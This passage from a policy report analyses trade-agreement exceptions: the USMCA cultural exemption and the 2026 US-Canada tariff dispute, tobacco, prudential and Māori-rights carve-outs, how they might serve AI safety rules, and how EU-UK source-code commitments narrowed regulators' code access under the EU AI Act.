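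That comparison answers the charge of discrimination well, but it does not address Geist's objection, because the ban on performance requirements applies even when a government imposes the same condition on its own firms. Stephens's point about the services chapter responds to Geist more directly, but whether it holds depends on how each streamer operates. A company with a subsidiary in Canada has an investment there, so a rule on how that subsidiary spends its money could fall under both the investment and services chapters, much as Canada's magazine tax could fall under both GATT and GATS.

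The prominence rule seems to need the exemption more than the payments did. An American industry group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that a streamed show is a digital product, which would bring it under the USMCA's digital trade chapter. If a panel agreed, it would not matter that Netflix gets the same treatment as a Canadian streamer, because the rule favours Canadian programmes over American ones on every service. Stephens replies that streamed content is part of a service. No panel has decided the point.

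If the United States did retaliate, the two governments would also have to argue about the amount. The same industry group puts the cost of the 5% contribution at US$400 million to US$500 million a year. Law's figure of C$200 million is about US$145 million, roughly a third of that. It would be even harder to put a dollar figure on a prominence rule, because that would depend on how much an American show loses when a Canadian one takes its place on the home screen.

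In an earlier post, Stephens doubted that Canada would ever rely on the exemption, because retaliation would set one Canadian industry or region against another. Stephens thought the government would be more likely to amend the rule. But the post also suggested that Canada might accept retaliation, because the United States had already put tariffs of 25% to 50% on Canadian cars, lumber, steel and aluminium, and a further US$400 million looked minor by comparison.

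### The USMCA review and the 50% tariffs

The USMCA lasts sixteen years, and its members can extend it at a review after six. In July 2026 Canada and Mexico were willing to extend it but the United States declined, as Percival (2026) reports in *Canada eyes trade deal with Trump within two weeks*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on its new Canadian tariffs explained the refusal by calling the agreement "not sufficiently beneficial" to the United States. The agreement stays in force but will expire in 2036 unless all three governments agree to extend it. If it expires, the cultural exemption will lapse along with the obligations it limits.

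President Trump signed the three proclamations behind those tariffs on 20 July, using Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930. This law lets a president charge duties of up to 50% on goods from a country that treats American commerce worse than that of other foreign countries. No president had used it to impose tariffs before, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Section 338 Tariffs Canada*. Morrison Foerster's *Revival of a Dormant Tariff Authority* (2026) links its revival to a Supreme Court decision in February that stopped the president from imposing tariffs under an emergency-powers law.

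Each proclamation addressed one complaint. The first concerned the tariffs Canada had imposed on American cars in response to American tariffs. The others concerned cheese quotas that were tighter for the United States than for the EU, and provincial bans on American alcohol. The 50% duties applied to unrelated products, from hockey sticks to cement, even those that qualify for duty-free treatment under the USMCA.

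Section 338 would have been awkward to use against the streaming rules, because it requires discrimination against American commerce relative to that of other foreign countries, and the rules treat all foreign streamers alike. Section 301, which the House bill would use, has no such requirement.

The duties were due to start on 19 August, but on 18 August Trump announced a deal and postponed them to 12:01 a.m. on 22 August, as Willson International's *Temporary Suspension of Section 338 Tariffs* (2026) records. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, wrote that the deal would include "digital trade alignment" but did not explain the phrase. Geist took it to mean formal commitments on the digital services tax and the streaming payments, both of which Canada had already conceded. The talks broke down late on 21 August, and the tariffs took effect that night.

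### What broke the talks

Carney gave culture as one of the reasons. On 24 August he said that the United States had pressed Canada over its prominence rules and had complained about French-language labels (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canadian culture, French are fundamental rights — not trade irritants, Carney says*). Janice Charette, Canada's chief negotiator, later said of the prominence rules that on the last night "the Americans were still asking for us to remove those provisions". She said Canada was prepared to discuss the payments but would never compromise on measures protecting French. The United States also wanted some say over Canada's future trade agreements, and Charette's team could not tell whether this meant consultation or a veto.

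The American side denied that culture was the cause. Trump denied that Washington had sought changes to French-language laws (Global News, *French language takes surprise central role in U.S.-Canada trade dispute*, 2026). Greer told the CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, on 26 August that the United States had only "highlighted" the prominence rules and would not "let a good deal go by" over them. According to Greer, all was well after Trump and Carney spoke by phone on the Tuesday, but Canada then raised new demands at the last minute. Smith (2026), in *Greer’s version and his telling non-denials*, objects that Greer left out Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's role and played down disagreements over how to carry out the deal.

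Dominic LeBlanc, the Canadian minister responsible for trade with the United States, welcomed Greer's remarks as a withdrawal of the American demands on French and culture (The News International, *US backs off French language demands in Canada trade dispute, LeBlanc says*, 2026). Stephens thinks Greer did not say the United States had withdrawn them. The USTR's 2026 list of foreign trade barriers included Quebec's Bill 109, a December 2025 law on French-language content on streaming services. The law is not yet in force, and it is too recent for the protection the USMCA gives to older provincial measures. In *Why Ottawa Will Likely Join the U.S* (2026), Geist predicts that Canada's federal government would support a constitutional challenge to the law, because broadcasting is a federal matter.

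The two accounts differ only on how much the prominence rules mattered. Greer conceded that the United States raised the rules when he used the word "highlighted", and Charette's statement is direct evidence that it kept doing so. Stephens attributes the collapse mainly to vehicles. Lutnick and Peter Navarro, a presidential adviser, reportedly intervened near the end to exclude medium and heavy trucks from the tariff relief that Canada expected. Canada's ambassador, Mark Wiseman, confirmed that French-language content was part of the dispute but said that no single issue had ended the talks.

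Carney's government also had a reason to stress culture, since defending it was popular and several by-elections were weeks away. The later negotiations suggest that goods mattered more. *Trump administration signals opening for Canada trade deal* (Percival, 2026) reports that the main obstacles in late November were cars, steel, aluminium and lumber. Culture probably made the deal harder for Canada to accept, but the evidence does not show that Canada would have rejected an agreement it otherwise liked because of it.

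### Did the United States ever invoke Article 32.6?

The United States does not appear to have invoked its right to retaliate under Article 32.6. The fact sheet on the Section 338 tariffs cites cars, alcohol and dairy but does not mention culture or the exemption. The White House's *Imposing Additional Duties to Offset Canadian Discrimination* (2026), the proclamation on cars, bases its findings entirely on Canada's vehicle tariffs. When Geist and Stephens debated Article 32.6 retaliation in May and June 2026, both treated it as a possibility.

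One likely reason is that there was little to retaliate against. The courts had suspended the 5% contribution, the government disowned the 15% rule within two weeks, and the CRTC had not written the prominence requirements. A response of "equivalent commercial effect" would be close to zero, because nobody had made any payments.

Section 338 also allowed far larger retaliation than Article 32.6 would have. In September Canada put tariffs on C$27.6 billion of American goods, having promised to match the American action dollar for dollar. If the American duties covered about as much trade, a 50% rate would raise nearly C$14 billion a year before any fall in sales, about seventy times the value of the 5% contribution. Stephens concludes that the wording of the exemption hardly matters to the current administration: "If they want to impose a tariff, they'll find a pretext." Law says the United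 States could have taken its discrimination claim to a USMCA panel but chose "brute trade power" instead.

The clause may still have influenced Canada. Geist and the American industry group both used it in 2026 to argue that the streaming rules would cost Canada hundreds of millions of dollars in tariffs, and the government dropped the payments soon after Geist's warning. But the United States was also preparing for the USMCA review and had several other ways to impose tariffs, so it is hard to say how much of the pressure came from Article 32.6.

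### The talks in December 2026

Both governments added to their measures during the autumn. On 29 September the United States banned imports of some Canadian goods, including alcoholic drinks, motorcycles and certain dairy products, in response to Canada's tariffs. A proclamation on 23 October removed 22 categories of goods from the Section 338 list and added about 100, according to Newsroom America's *Trump Reshuffles Section 338 Canada Tariff List* (2026). The first lawsuit against the duties was then before the US Court of International Trade.

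Negotiations picked up again after Trump and Carney spoke by telephone around the start of November, according to CP24's *PM Carney says Canada-U.S. trade talks have intensified* (2026). On 2 December, Canadian officials hoped to reach a preliminary deal within two weeks, most likely at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has threatened to double the tariff on Canadian cars to 50% on 1 January but has not signed the order. Carney expects any deal to remove the Section 338 duties entirely. Charette has said a full return to tariff-free trade may not be possible.

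Steve Verheul, who helped negotiate the USMCA for Canada, warns against an interim deal that leaves some American tariffs in place, because it would make it harder for Canada to get them removed in the wider negotiation over the agreement's future. Article 32.6 could also change in that negotiation. Canada's cultural organisations want its retaliation clause deleted, while the House bill's criticism of the definition suggests that some in Congress would rather narrow the exemption.

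## Carve-outs for tobacco, financial regulation and Māori rights

Canada had to accept an American right to retaliate in exchange for its cultural exemption. Other governments have protected a policy without giving trading partners that right. Health campaigners won a clause on tobacco in the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), which twelve Pacific countries signed in 2016. GATS has included a clause on financial regulation since 1995. Since 2001, New Zealand has put a clause for the Māori, its indigenous people, into most of its trade agreements.

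### Tobacco and the investors who sued

In 2011 Australia passed a plain-packaging law, which replaced brand designs on cigarette packs with drab brown packaging, large health warnings and brand names in standard type. Philip Morris Asia, the Hong Kong arm of the cigarette company Philip Morris, took Australia to arbitration under a 1993 investment treaty between Australia and Hong Kong, as UPS had done to Canada under NAFTA. It claimed compensation, arguing that the law destroyed the value of its trademarks.

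The arbitrators dismissed Philip Morris's claim against Australia in December 2015 without deciding whether plain packaging breached the treaty. Philip Morris had moved its Australian business under the Hong Kong company in February 2011, ten months after the government announced its plan. The tribunal held that this was an abuse of the treaty because the dispute was already foreseeable. An investor that had owned the business for longer could have got a ruling on the packaging law. Uruguay got such a ruling on its own cigarette-pack rules and won in July 2016, six years after Philip Morris filed its claim.

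TPP negotiators settled the text in October 2015, while both cases were still open. According to *The Trans-Pacific Partnership Tobacco Carve-Out Precedent*, several of the governments and many health advocates wanted to stop tobacco companies from using the new agreement as they had used older investment treaties. The O'Neill Institute's *Is the Trans-Pacific Partnership a win for tobacco control* credits lobbying by health, human rights and tobacco-control groups. Malaysia had proposed in 2013 to exclude tobacco control from the whole agreement, but the final clause is much narrower.

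That clause is Article 29.5, in the TPP's *Exceptions and General Provisions* chapter. It lets a government "elect to deny" investors the right to arbitrate a claim against a tobacco control measure. The government can do this before or during a claim, and the arbitrators must then dismiss it. The definition covers any measure related to the production or consumption of manufactured tobacco products, including packaging and advertising rules and the inspections that enforce them. It excludes measures on tobacco leaf that has not yet reached a manufacturer, so a foreign leaf grower could still sue over those measures.

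The government does not have to show that its measure is necessary, or even that it treats foreign firms fairly. Arbitrators could presumably still check whether a measure fits the definition, but a packaging rule plainly would fit.

The clause removes only investors' ability to sue over tobacco measures. New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre points out that the TPP's substantive duties still apply to these measures, including national treatment and the rules on expropriation. A footnote to Article 29.5 expressly preserves other governments' right to enforce those duties through the ordinary dispute procedure. *To what extent does a tobacco carve-out protect public health* (Hirono, Gleeson and Freeman, 2016) puts "win" in quotation marks when describing the clause.

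From 2012, Ukraine, Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia challenged Australia's plain-packaging law for tobacco at the WTO. Philip Morris and British American Tobacco helped some of them with their legal costs. Ukraine later dropped out. The others argued that plain packaging restricted trade more than necessary, in breach of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, and interfered unjustifiably with trademarks, in breach of its agreement on intellectual property.

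A panel rejected the complaints in June 2018. It found that plain packaging, together with Australia's other measures, helped to reduce smoking, and that the complainants had not shown that plain packaging restricted trade more than necessary. The Appellate Body upheld the result in June 2020, in the last appeal it completed. Australia won on the merits under ordinary trade rules, with no exemption for tobacco, but the case took eight years.

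The delay also affected New Zealand. Its government introduced a plain-packaging bill in 2013, but parliament passed it only in September 2016, after the Hong Kong claim had failed. Article 29.5 would shorten such a wait when an investor threatens a claim, but not when a government does.

The United States withdrew from the TPP in January 2017. The other eleven countries kept Article 29.5 in the successor agreement, the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which took effect in December 2018. No published award has applied the clause. It may have deterred claims, or tobacco companies may have given up on arbitration after losing to Australia and Uruguay.

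### The prudential carve-out in GATS

Prudential regulation keeps banks, insurers and other financial firms sound, for example by requiring banks to hold enough capital to absorb losses. When governments negotiated GATS, finance ministries and central banks did not want trade panels to review such rules the way they would review rules on hotels or trucking. They obtained an Annex on Financial Services, whose paragraph 2(a) allows a member to take measures "for prudential reasons" despite any other provision of GATS. The listed reasons include protecting depositors and ensuring "the integrity and stability of the financial system", but other prudential reasons also qualify.

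The paragraph ends with the condition that measures that do not conform with GATS must not serve "as a means of avoiding the Member's commitments or obligations". Critics, among them Lori Wallach and Todd Tucker of the American campaign group Public Citizen, thought this condition cancelled the rest of the paragraph, since any measure that breaches a commitment could be said to avoid it. Martin and Mercurio (2018), in *Towards a Convergence of Trade and Investment Law*, disagree and read it as a good-faith test that catches protectionism presented as financial regulation.

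Martin and Mercurio have the better argument. The condition applies only to measures that do not conform with GATS, so the drafters must have expected some non-conforming measures to be lawful.

Governments keep copying the clause, evidently because they find it useful. Martin and Mercurio examined 27 recent trade and investment agreements and found that 17 had an express clause on prudential measures and two more incorporated the GATS annex. Every US free trade agreement except the one with Jordan has such a clause.

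#### Argentina – Financial Services

For twenty years no government relied on paragraph 2(a) in a dispute. Then Panama challenged eight measures that Argentina applied to countries it classed as "non-cooperative" because they did not exchange tax information with it. Argentina defended two of the measures as prudential: its requirements for foreign reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, and its conditions for access to the Argentine capital market.

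The panel, which reported in September 2015, analyzed the phrase "for prudential reasons" in two parts. It first considered the reasons themselves and accepted that Argentina's were prudential. The ruling thus leaves countries room to determine their own prudential reasons.

The panel then read the word "for" as requiring "a rational relationship of cause and effect" between the measure and the reason for it. Argentina failed this test. *WTaxO Lesson #1* (Tucker 2015) explains that Argentina dropped its sanctions against a tax haven once the haven began negotiating, even though the haven was no more transparent than a country still under sanctions. If secrecy was the danger, a rule that ignored how secretive a country was was not aimed at it. According to the WTO's record of the panel's conclusions, Argentina had not taken either measure for prudential reasons.

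The panel did not go on to apply the sentence about avoiding commitments, so its meaning remains open.

The panel had ruled in Panama's favour on the two measures, but Panama appealed one point. It argued that paragraph 2(a), headed "Domestic Regulation", covers only domestic regulation and so cannot excuse limits on market access. The WTO Appellate Body rejected this in April 2016. It held that the paragraph covers any type of measure affecting financial services and can excuse a breach of any GATS obligation, including national treatment and the most-favoured-nation rule.

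Nobody appealed the panel's reading of "for". McGivern, a lawyer at White & Case, notes that the meaning of "prudential reasons" must also wait for another case. The panel's reading carries even less weight because Argentina turned out not to need the carve-out. The Appellate Body reversed the findings of breach after deciding that the panel had not properly established that the services of the two groups of countries were alike.

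#### Easier to meet than a necessity test

Argentina defended its other six measures under a GATS general exception for measures "necessary" to enforce a lawful domestic rule. Under that exception, the Appellate Body expected a panel to weigh how much a measure contributes to its aim against how much it restricts trade. Paragraph 2(a) does not contain the word "necessary". The United States, a third party in the case, argued in USTR's *Argentina* that a government therefore need not show that its prudential measure is necessary or the least restrictive available. It also argued that prudential measures include precautionary ones.

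The panel's test fits that view because a government has to show a sensible connection between the rule and the risk, but does not have to prove that a milder rule would fail. Argentina's measures were poorly suited to any such test. Its six other measures passed the necessity test but failed the conditions against arbitrary discrimination, because Argentina showed the same leniency towards countries that had only begun to negotiate.

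The prudential carve-out is hard to judge from one case. *The prudential carve-out*, from the South African trade law centre tralac, suggests that disputes have been rare partly because of other provisions in the annex, such as those on cooperation. One of these lets a member recognise another country's prudential measures. The annex also requires panels in such cases to have expertise in the financial service concerned. Governments may also avoid bringing cases because each regulates banks and would not want a ruling that restricted its own supervisors.

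### New Zealand's Treaty of Waitangi exception

The British Crown and Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840. New Zealand governments, still called the Crown in this context, have duties to Māori under the Treaty. The Waitangi Tribunal, a standing commission of inquiry, investigates claims that the Crown has breached it.

Māori concern about trade agreements began with the WTO. An amendment to New Zealand's implementing law that would have stopped WTO membership from overriding the Treaty of Waitangi failed by 42 votes to 40, according to Ngā Toki Whakarururanga's *Informal Aide de Memoire on the Treaty of Waitangi Exception* (2025). Ngā Toki Whakarururanga is a Māori trade body that grew out of the claims described below, and it is critical of the exception the government later adopted. After further protests in the late 1990s over a proposed investment treaty, the government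 included a Treaty of Waitangi exception in its agreement with Singapore, which took effect in January 2001. It has used nearly the same words ever since, including in Article 29.6 of the TPP.

The article lets New Zealand adopt measures "it deems necessary to accord more favourable treatment to Maori", including to fulfil its obligations under the Treaty of Waitangi. Such measures must not amount to arbitrary or unjustified discrimination against foreigners or to a disguised restriction on trade. A panel may not interpret the Treaty and can decide only whether a measure is inconsistent with another country's rights under the agreement.

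New Zealand therefore judges what its Treaty requires, and a panel judges whether the resulting measure discriminates without good reason. New Zealand has not yet had to rely on the clause in a dispute. Ngā Toki Whakarururanga adds that nobody outside government knows whether the clause has influenced policy, because officials routinely black out their assessments of it before releasing documents.

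#### Two findings by the Waitangi Tribunal

In 2016 the Tribunal examined the exception in the TPP and found no breach of the Treaty. It concluded that the clause would probably work "substantially as intended" and gave Māori interests a reasonable degree of protection. But it doubted whether "more favourable treatment" covered everything the Crown might need to do, and it worried that the threat of claims by foreign investors would deter the Crown from acting. Of the three expert witnesses, Jane Kelsey thought the exception fundamentally flawed, Amokura Kawharu wanted to delete the words "more favourable treatment", and Penelope Ridings considered the clause fit for purpose.

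Five years later the Tribunal examined how the exception worked with the CPTPP's electronic commerce chapter, which limits a government's power to restrict flows of data abroad, require companies to keep data in the country, and demand source code. The Waitangi Tribunal (2021) concluded that the risks to Māori interests were significant and that relying on the agreement's exceptions to reduce them fell short of the Crown's duty of active protection. It found a breach of the Treaty of Waitangi.

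The phrase "more favourable treatment" helps to explain the difference. It fits a grant or quota reserved for Māori firms. A rule requiring every company to store health records in New Zealand, partly so that Māori could control data about their own communities, may fall outside the clause. It would treat Māori no better than anyone else, even though its purpose would be to honour the Treaty. If local Māori data centres gained business from the rule, a complainant could also call it disguised protection. A government unsure how a panel would decide might not make the rule.

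The Tribunal called the risk hard to measure, and it made no recommendations, partly because the Crown had already changed how it consulted Māori. MFAT's *Wai 2522 E-commerce Report* (2022), advice from New Zealand's foreign ministry to its trade minister, proposed continued engagement and described a public announcement as unnecessary. The Tribunal's findings do not usually bind the government. In August 2026 ministers continued a review of Treaty clauses in domestic law after the Tribunal found that their handling of it breached Treaty principles (Te Ao Māori News' *Government rejects tribunal call to halt Treaty Clause Review* (2026)).

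Even so, the finding influenced later agreements. MFAT says it led to changes in the text of New Zealand's agreement with the European Union. That agreement's digital trade chapter "shall not apply" to measures New Zealand deems necessary to protect or promote Māori rights and interests. The troublesome phrase is gone, but the ban on arbitrary discrimination remains. New Zealand made no commitment on source code in its agreement with Britain, and *Digital Trade Rulez*, in the trade newsletter Most Favoured Nation, attributes this to the Tribunal's report.

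The protection still has gaps. The EU agreement's services chapter also covers computer services but has only the old exception. A complainant could therefore challenge a data rule as a restriction on services, much as the United States challenged Canada's advertising tax as a tax on goods. The WTO's goods agreements contain no Treaty exception either. The Clean Economy Agreement that New Zealand signed under the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework has a paragraph on indigenous rights, but a footnote says the paragraph is not a carve-out or an exception.

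### How the three clauses differ

| | Tobacco (TPP, Article 29.5) | Financial regulation (GATS annex) | Māori rights (TPP, Article 29.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it switches off | Investors' right to sue | Any GATS obligation | Any obligation in the agreement |
| Link between measure and aim | "Related to" tobacco | "For" prudential reasons | New Zealand "deems" it necessary |
| Who decides | The government, within a treaty definition | A panel, which tests the link | New Zealand on need, a panel on discrimination |
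| Safeguard against abuse | None in the clause | No avoidance of commitments | No arbitrary discrimination or disguised restriction |
| Where a case can still come from | Other governments | Other governments, under GATS or another agreement | Other governments, and investors where the agreement allows |
| Record | No published award | One panel ruling, against Argentina | Never used in a dispute |

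The tobacco clause gives the most certain protection, because the government only has to invoke it, but it stops only one type of lawsuit. The financial regulation and Māori rights clauses cover far more obligations, but a panel can still review some aspects of their use. That is probably why trading partners accepted them, since a clause with no review and no limits would let a government undo the whole agreement.

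### Which design an AI safety clause could copy

Prudential regulation is the closest match to AI safety rules. A capital rule applies to every bank above a certain size, wherever its owners live, and aims to prevent a failure that would mostly hurt people outside the bank. A mandated evaluation for every AI model above a computing threshold works in a similar way. Both rules also act before any harm has happened, so it matters whether an exception covers measures "for" a purpose or only those "necessary" to it. Australia could defend plain packaging under a necessity test because it had several years of smoking data. A government trying to prevent a rare disaster will have no such record, so a test that requires only a rational connection to the danger would suit it better.

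The Argentine case also suggests how an AI safety law could fail a trade challenge. A country might require safety tests for all powerful models but exempt developers from countries that are negotiating an AI agreement with it. Those developers' models would be no safer than others, so the exemption would be unrelated to the risk, and a panel would probably reject the defence. A waiver for models that a competent foreign institute had already tested would be much easier to justify. An exemption for local start-ups would need a reason connected to danger, such as the small size of their models.

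An AI clause modelled on the GATS annex would have to cover GATT and the TBT Agreement too, because the annex does not excuse breaches of those agreements, which would still govern AI models built into goods. The clause would also need its own list of aims. "Integrity and stability of the financial system" has a fairly settled meaning, but "AI safety" could cover anything from stopping AI from helping terrorists make weapons to preventing offensive chatbot replies, and trading partners would resist a term that broad.

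Panels would also have less to guide them in AI disputes. Banking supervisors have agreed minimum standards through the Basel Committee since the 1980s, so a panel can compare a disputed capital rule with common practice. AI testing has no standards as settled as these. A panel might have to decide for itself whether a computing threshold is a good measure of danger, so the annex's requirement that panellists have relevant expertise would be worth copying.

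Another approach is New Zealand's clause, which bars trade panels from interpreting the Treaty of Waitangi but lets them rule on discrimination. An AI clause could similarly bar a panel from reopening a regulator's finding that a model is dangerous, while letting it ask whether domestic and foreign models faced the same tests. The AI clause should leave out New Zealand's phrase "more favourable treatment", because a safety rule ought not to favour anyone.

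The tobacco clause would be a useful addition to agreements that allow investor claims. The USMCA does not let American investors sue Canada over new measures, but the CPTPP allows such claims by investors from most of its members. An American developer with a real business in Japan or Singapore might sue Canada through that subsidiary over an order to delay a model or open it to inspectors. A shell company would have a weaker claim, because the CPTPP lets a government refuse protection to a firm with no substantial business in the country it claims as its home.

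The hardest part is getting trading partners to agree. Almost every country regulates its own banks and wants to keep doing so, which helps explain why prudential clauses are so common. The New Zealand exception affects little foreign trade. An AI safety clause would mostly protect rules that bind American and Chinese developers, so their governments would have less to gain from it. But if the United States objected, it would have to explain why the lenient test it urged for financial regulation was wrong for AI.

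The first wording of an exception also matters because it can be hard to change later. In 2016, New Zealand's officials argued against improving their exception, saying other countries would treat a new text as an admission that the old one was weak. The clause written for Singapore in 2001 therefore went almost unchanged into agreements covering data and source code. The same could happen with AI. PECC (2025), a Pacific research and business network, recommends turning the CPTPP's electronic commerce chapter into a broader digital chapter that includes AI governance. If members did so without revisiting the exceptions, New Zealand would be defending AI rules with a clause that the Tribunal has already found inadequate for data.

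## How a trade agreement changed the source-code rules in the EU AI Act

In 2021, the European Commission narrowed its draft of the AI Act because of a commitment in the Trade and Cooperation Agreement, which the EU and Britain concluded after Britain left the EU. The commitment was similar to New Zealand's commitments on data and source code, which the Waitangi Tribunal criticised the same year. Britain had not complained, and the draft was not yet public. The Commission's own trade department compared the draft with the agreement and asked for changes.

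### What Article 207 forbids

Source code is the text programmers write to create a program. A competitor who obtained it could see how the program works and copy the product. Negotiators wrote source-code clauses because some governments had demanded the code from foreign companies. Article 207 of the agreement, which Most Favoured Nation reproduces in full, bars each side from requiring "the transfer of, or access to" the source code of software owned by a person or company from the other side.

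Under the article, courts and competition authorities can still demand source code. A regulatory body can also demand it under laws on "the protection of public safety with regard to users online", as long as it guards against unauthorised disclosure. Companies may hand over code voluntarily, for example under a contract. The article confirms that the agreement's general exceptions, security exceptions and prudential carve-out apply to certification procedures.

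The AI Act fits these exceptions only partly. Many of the systems it treats as high-risk sort job applicants, assess borrowers or control machinery, and the people they affect may not be "users online". For some products, the Act also relies on notified bodies, which are independent auditors that governments authorise to check products before sale. A private auditor may not count as a "regulatory body". Where these exceptions did not apply, the EU would have had to rely on a general exception.

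### What the trade department asked for

On 26 January 2021 Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, presented a study to members of the European Parliament and the Commission. The study concluded that the EU's position on source code in trade negotiations limited its ability to regulate AI, according to the University of Amsterdam's *New IViR study says EU position on source code endangers AI regulation* (2021).

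Irion later obtained internal Commission documents through a freedom of information request. *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes* (Bertuzzi, 2023), an article on the EU policy news site Euractiv, describes them. In a note dated 9 April 2021, the trade department thanked the digital policy department for changes it had made to the rules on technical documentation and asked for further changes to bring the draft into line with the agreement with Britain.

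The draft gave "full" access to source code both to notified bodies and to market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that check products already on sale. The trade department wanted "full" removed in both places. It also asked the drafters to specify that notified bodies would see code only to assess whether a high-risk system conformed to the Act, and that auditors and authorities would keep the code confidential. The proposal the Commission published later that month contained all these changes.

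The officials gave the trade agreement as their reason for the changes, which is unusually direct evidence that it caused them. It is less clear how much the changes mattered. A duty of confidentiality hinders a regulator little, and an auditor hired to assess conformity would rarely need the code for any other purpose. Deleting "full" probably matters most, since a developer that discloses part of its code can now argue that the part is enough.

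The changes also benefited American and Chinese companies. The EU's promise to Britain in Article 207 covers only software with British owners, but the AI Act applies the same rule to every developer.

The public learned about this slowly. In April 2023 a non-governmental organisation asked the Commission for its trade department's documents on the Act. The Commission withheld two documents entirely and parts of two others, arguing that releasing them could help the countries it was negotiating digital trade rules with. It gave wider access in September 2024, after the Act had become law, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give full public access*. The Ombudsman found no manifest error in the remaining redactions and closed the case as settled.

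### When authorities can see source code

The adopted Act limits access to source code more than the trade department had asked. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 74*, a market surveillance authority must make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to assess a high-risk system's conformity. It must also have exhausted tests and checks based on the developer's data and documents, or found them insufficient. Euractiv's account of the trade department's requests does not include this last condition, so Article 207 explains only part of the narrowing.

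The preceding paragraph of Article 74 still gives the same authorities "full" access to a system's documentation and its training, validation and testing data. The trade officials had less reason to object to that paragraph because Article 207 mentions only source code. A regulator can therefore get a developer's training data more easily than its code.

Annex VII of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lets notified bodies examine the trained model and its parameters instead of its source code, again as a last resort.

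The rules for general-purpose models are much broader. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, works under Article 92 of the Act, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what the Commission may demand. This includes source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while evaluators use it. Access can extend to everything the developer's own employees can access. The Commission must specify the means and the deadline in a formal decision, and the access must suit the aims of the evaluation, but the regulation does not make source code a last resort.

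| | High-risk systems (Article 74) | General-purpose models (Article 92) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | National market surveillance authorities | The Commission, including through independent experts |
| Source code | Only to assess conformity, after other checks have fallen short | Where appropriate to the evaluation |
| Model weights | Not mentioned | Listed |
| Other access | Documentation and data sets | Programming interfaces, hosting infrastructure, employee-level access |
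| Practical start | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2026 |

The last row reflects a delay. The obligations for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Systems built into products that already have their own EU safety laws have until 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities and auditors.

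An authority can request source code under Article 74 only to check requirements that have been postponed, so the power has little practical use before December 2027. The Commission's wider power over general-purpose models took effect on schedule. The regulation on evaluations entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports that a developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

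Article 207 applies to this wider power too. If the Commission demanded source code from a British developer, it could cite the exception for the safety of "users online". That exception would fit an evaluation of whether a chatbot harms the people who talk to it better than a test of whether a model helps someone build a weapon, because the weapon's victims need not be online. For the weapon test, the EU would probably turn to the general or security exceptions.

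### Why evaluators need more than source code

Suppose a bank screens loan applications with a conventional program. An inspector reading its source code might find a line that rejects anyone earning less than €20,000. If the bank uses a neural network instead, the code mostly tells the computer to multiply the applicant's details by a long list of numbers, called weights. No programmer writes the weights, because training adjusts them repeatedly until the network's answers match its examples. The rule for rejecting applicants is somewhere in the weights, so an inspector cannot find it by reading the code.

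A large language model works on the same principle, with many billions of weights. In *Written evidence* to a House of Lords inquiry in October 2024, Jones, Collins and colleagues wrote that outside auditors examining such a model need, at a minimum, access to its application programming interface (API). This is the channel through which other software sends the model requests, and it lets auditors run standard tests remotely.

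With the weights, auditors can also study activations, the intermediate values a model computes while producing an answer. They can calculate gradients, which show how small changes would alter the output and help testers find inputs that defeat the model's safeguards. Auditors may also need training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. In practice, most outside auditors have only the interface, and the developer often decides what they may test. Jones and colleagues warn that a weak audit can be worse than none if it makes the public trust an unsafe system.

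Source code can still show how a developer trained a model, which behavior it rewarded, and how the filters around the model decide which requests to block. Jones and colleagues consider it especially valuable for checks before release, when there are no incidents to investigate. But an evaluator would usually learn more about a frontier model's dangerous abilities from its weights than from its code.

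### Do the clauses cover model weights?

Article 207 does not define source code, and neither do most similar clauses. A panel would start from the ordinary meaning of the term, but Jones and colleagues report that computer scientists have no settled definition. Some also call machine-learning models "code", since a computer executes them. On a broad reading, a clause could cover algorithms, training data and even APIs. A regulator might then be unable to run even the simplest outside tests without relying on an exception.

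The narrower reading, which excludes model weights, seems better. Source code ordinarily means something a programmer writes, and the Commission's 2026 regulation lists source code and model weights separately. A panel would not have to follow one side's domestic law, but it could treat that list as evidence of how regulators use the terms.

A developer's government could credibly reply that the clause covers weights too. Negotiators wrote these clauses to protect valuable technology, and weights are usually the most valuable part of an AI model. A clause that protected only the code that runs the model would leave out most of what a rival would want to steal. Because panels also consider a treaty's purpose, a government that plans to demand weights should not assume that the clause allows this.

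Some newer agreements protect an algorithm only when it is embedded in source code. A footnote in Britain's digital trade agreement with Ukraine excludes the same algorithm "in any other form, including in prose". A regulator could therefore require a developer to explain in writing how its system works. A government could also cite the footnote to demand a model's weights, arguing that they are an algorithm in another form, although the drafters probably had documentation in mind.

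### The EU–India clause

The EU and India concluded negotiations on a trade agreement on 27 January 2026. The text is provisional until they sign it and binds them only after ratification, according to the European Commission's *EU-India Free Trade Agreement*. Article 9.9 of the digital trade chapter bars each side from demanding source code as a condition for the import, export, distribution, sale or use of software, or of products that contain it. India's Ministry of Commerce and Industry published the chapter as *Digital Trade* (2026).

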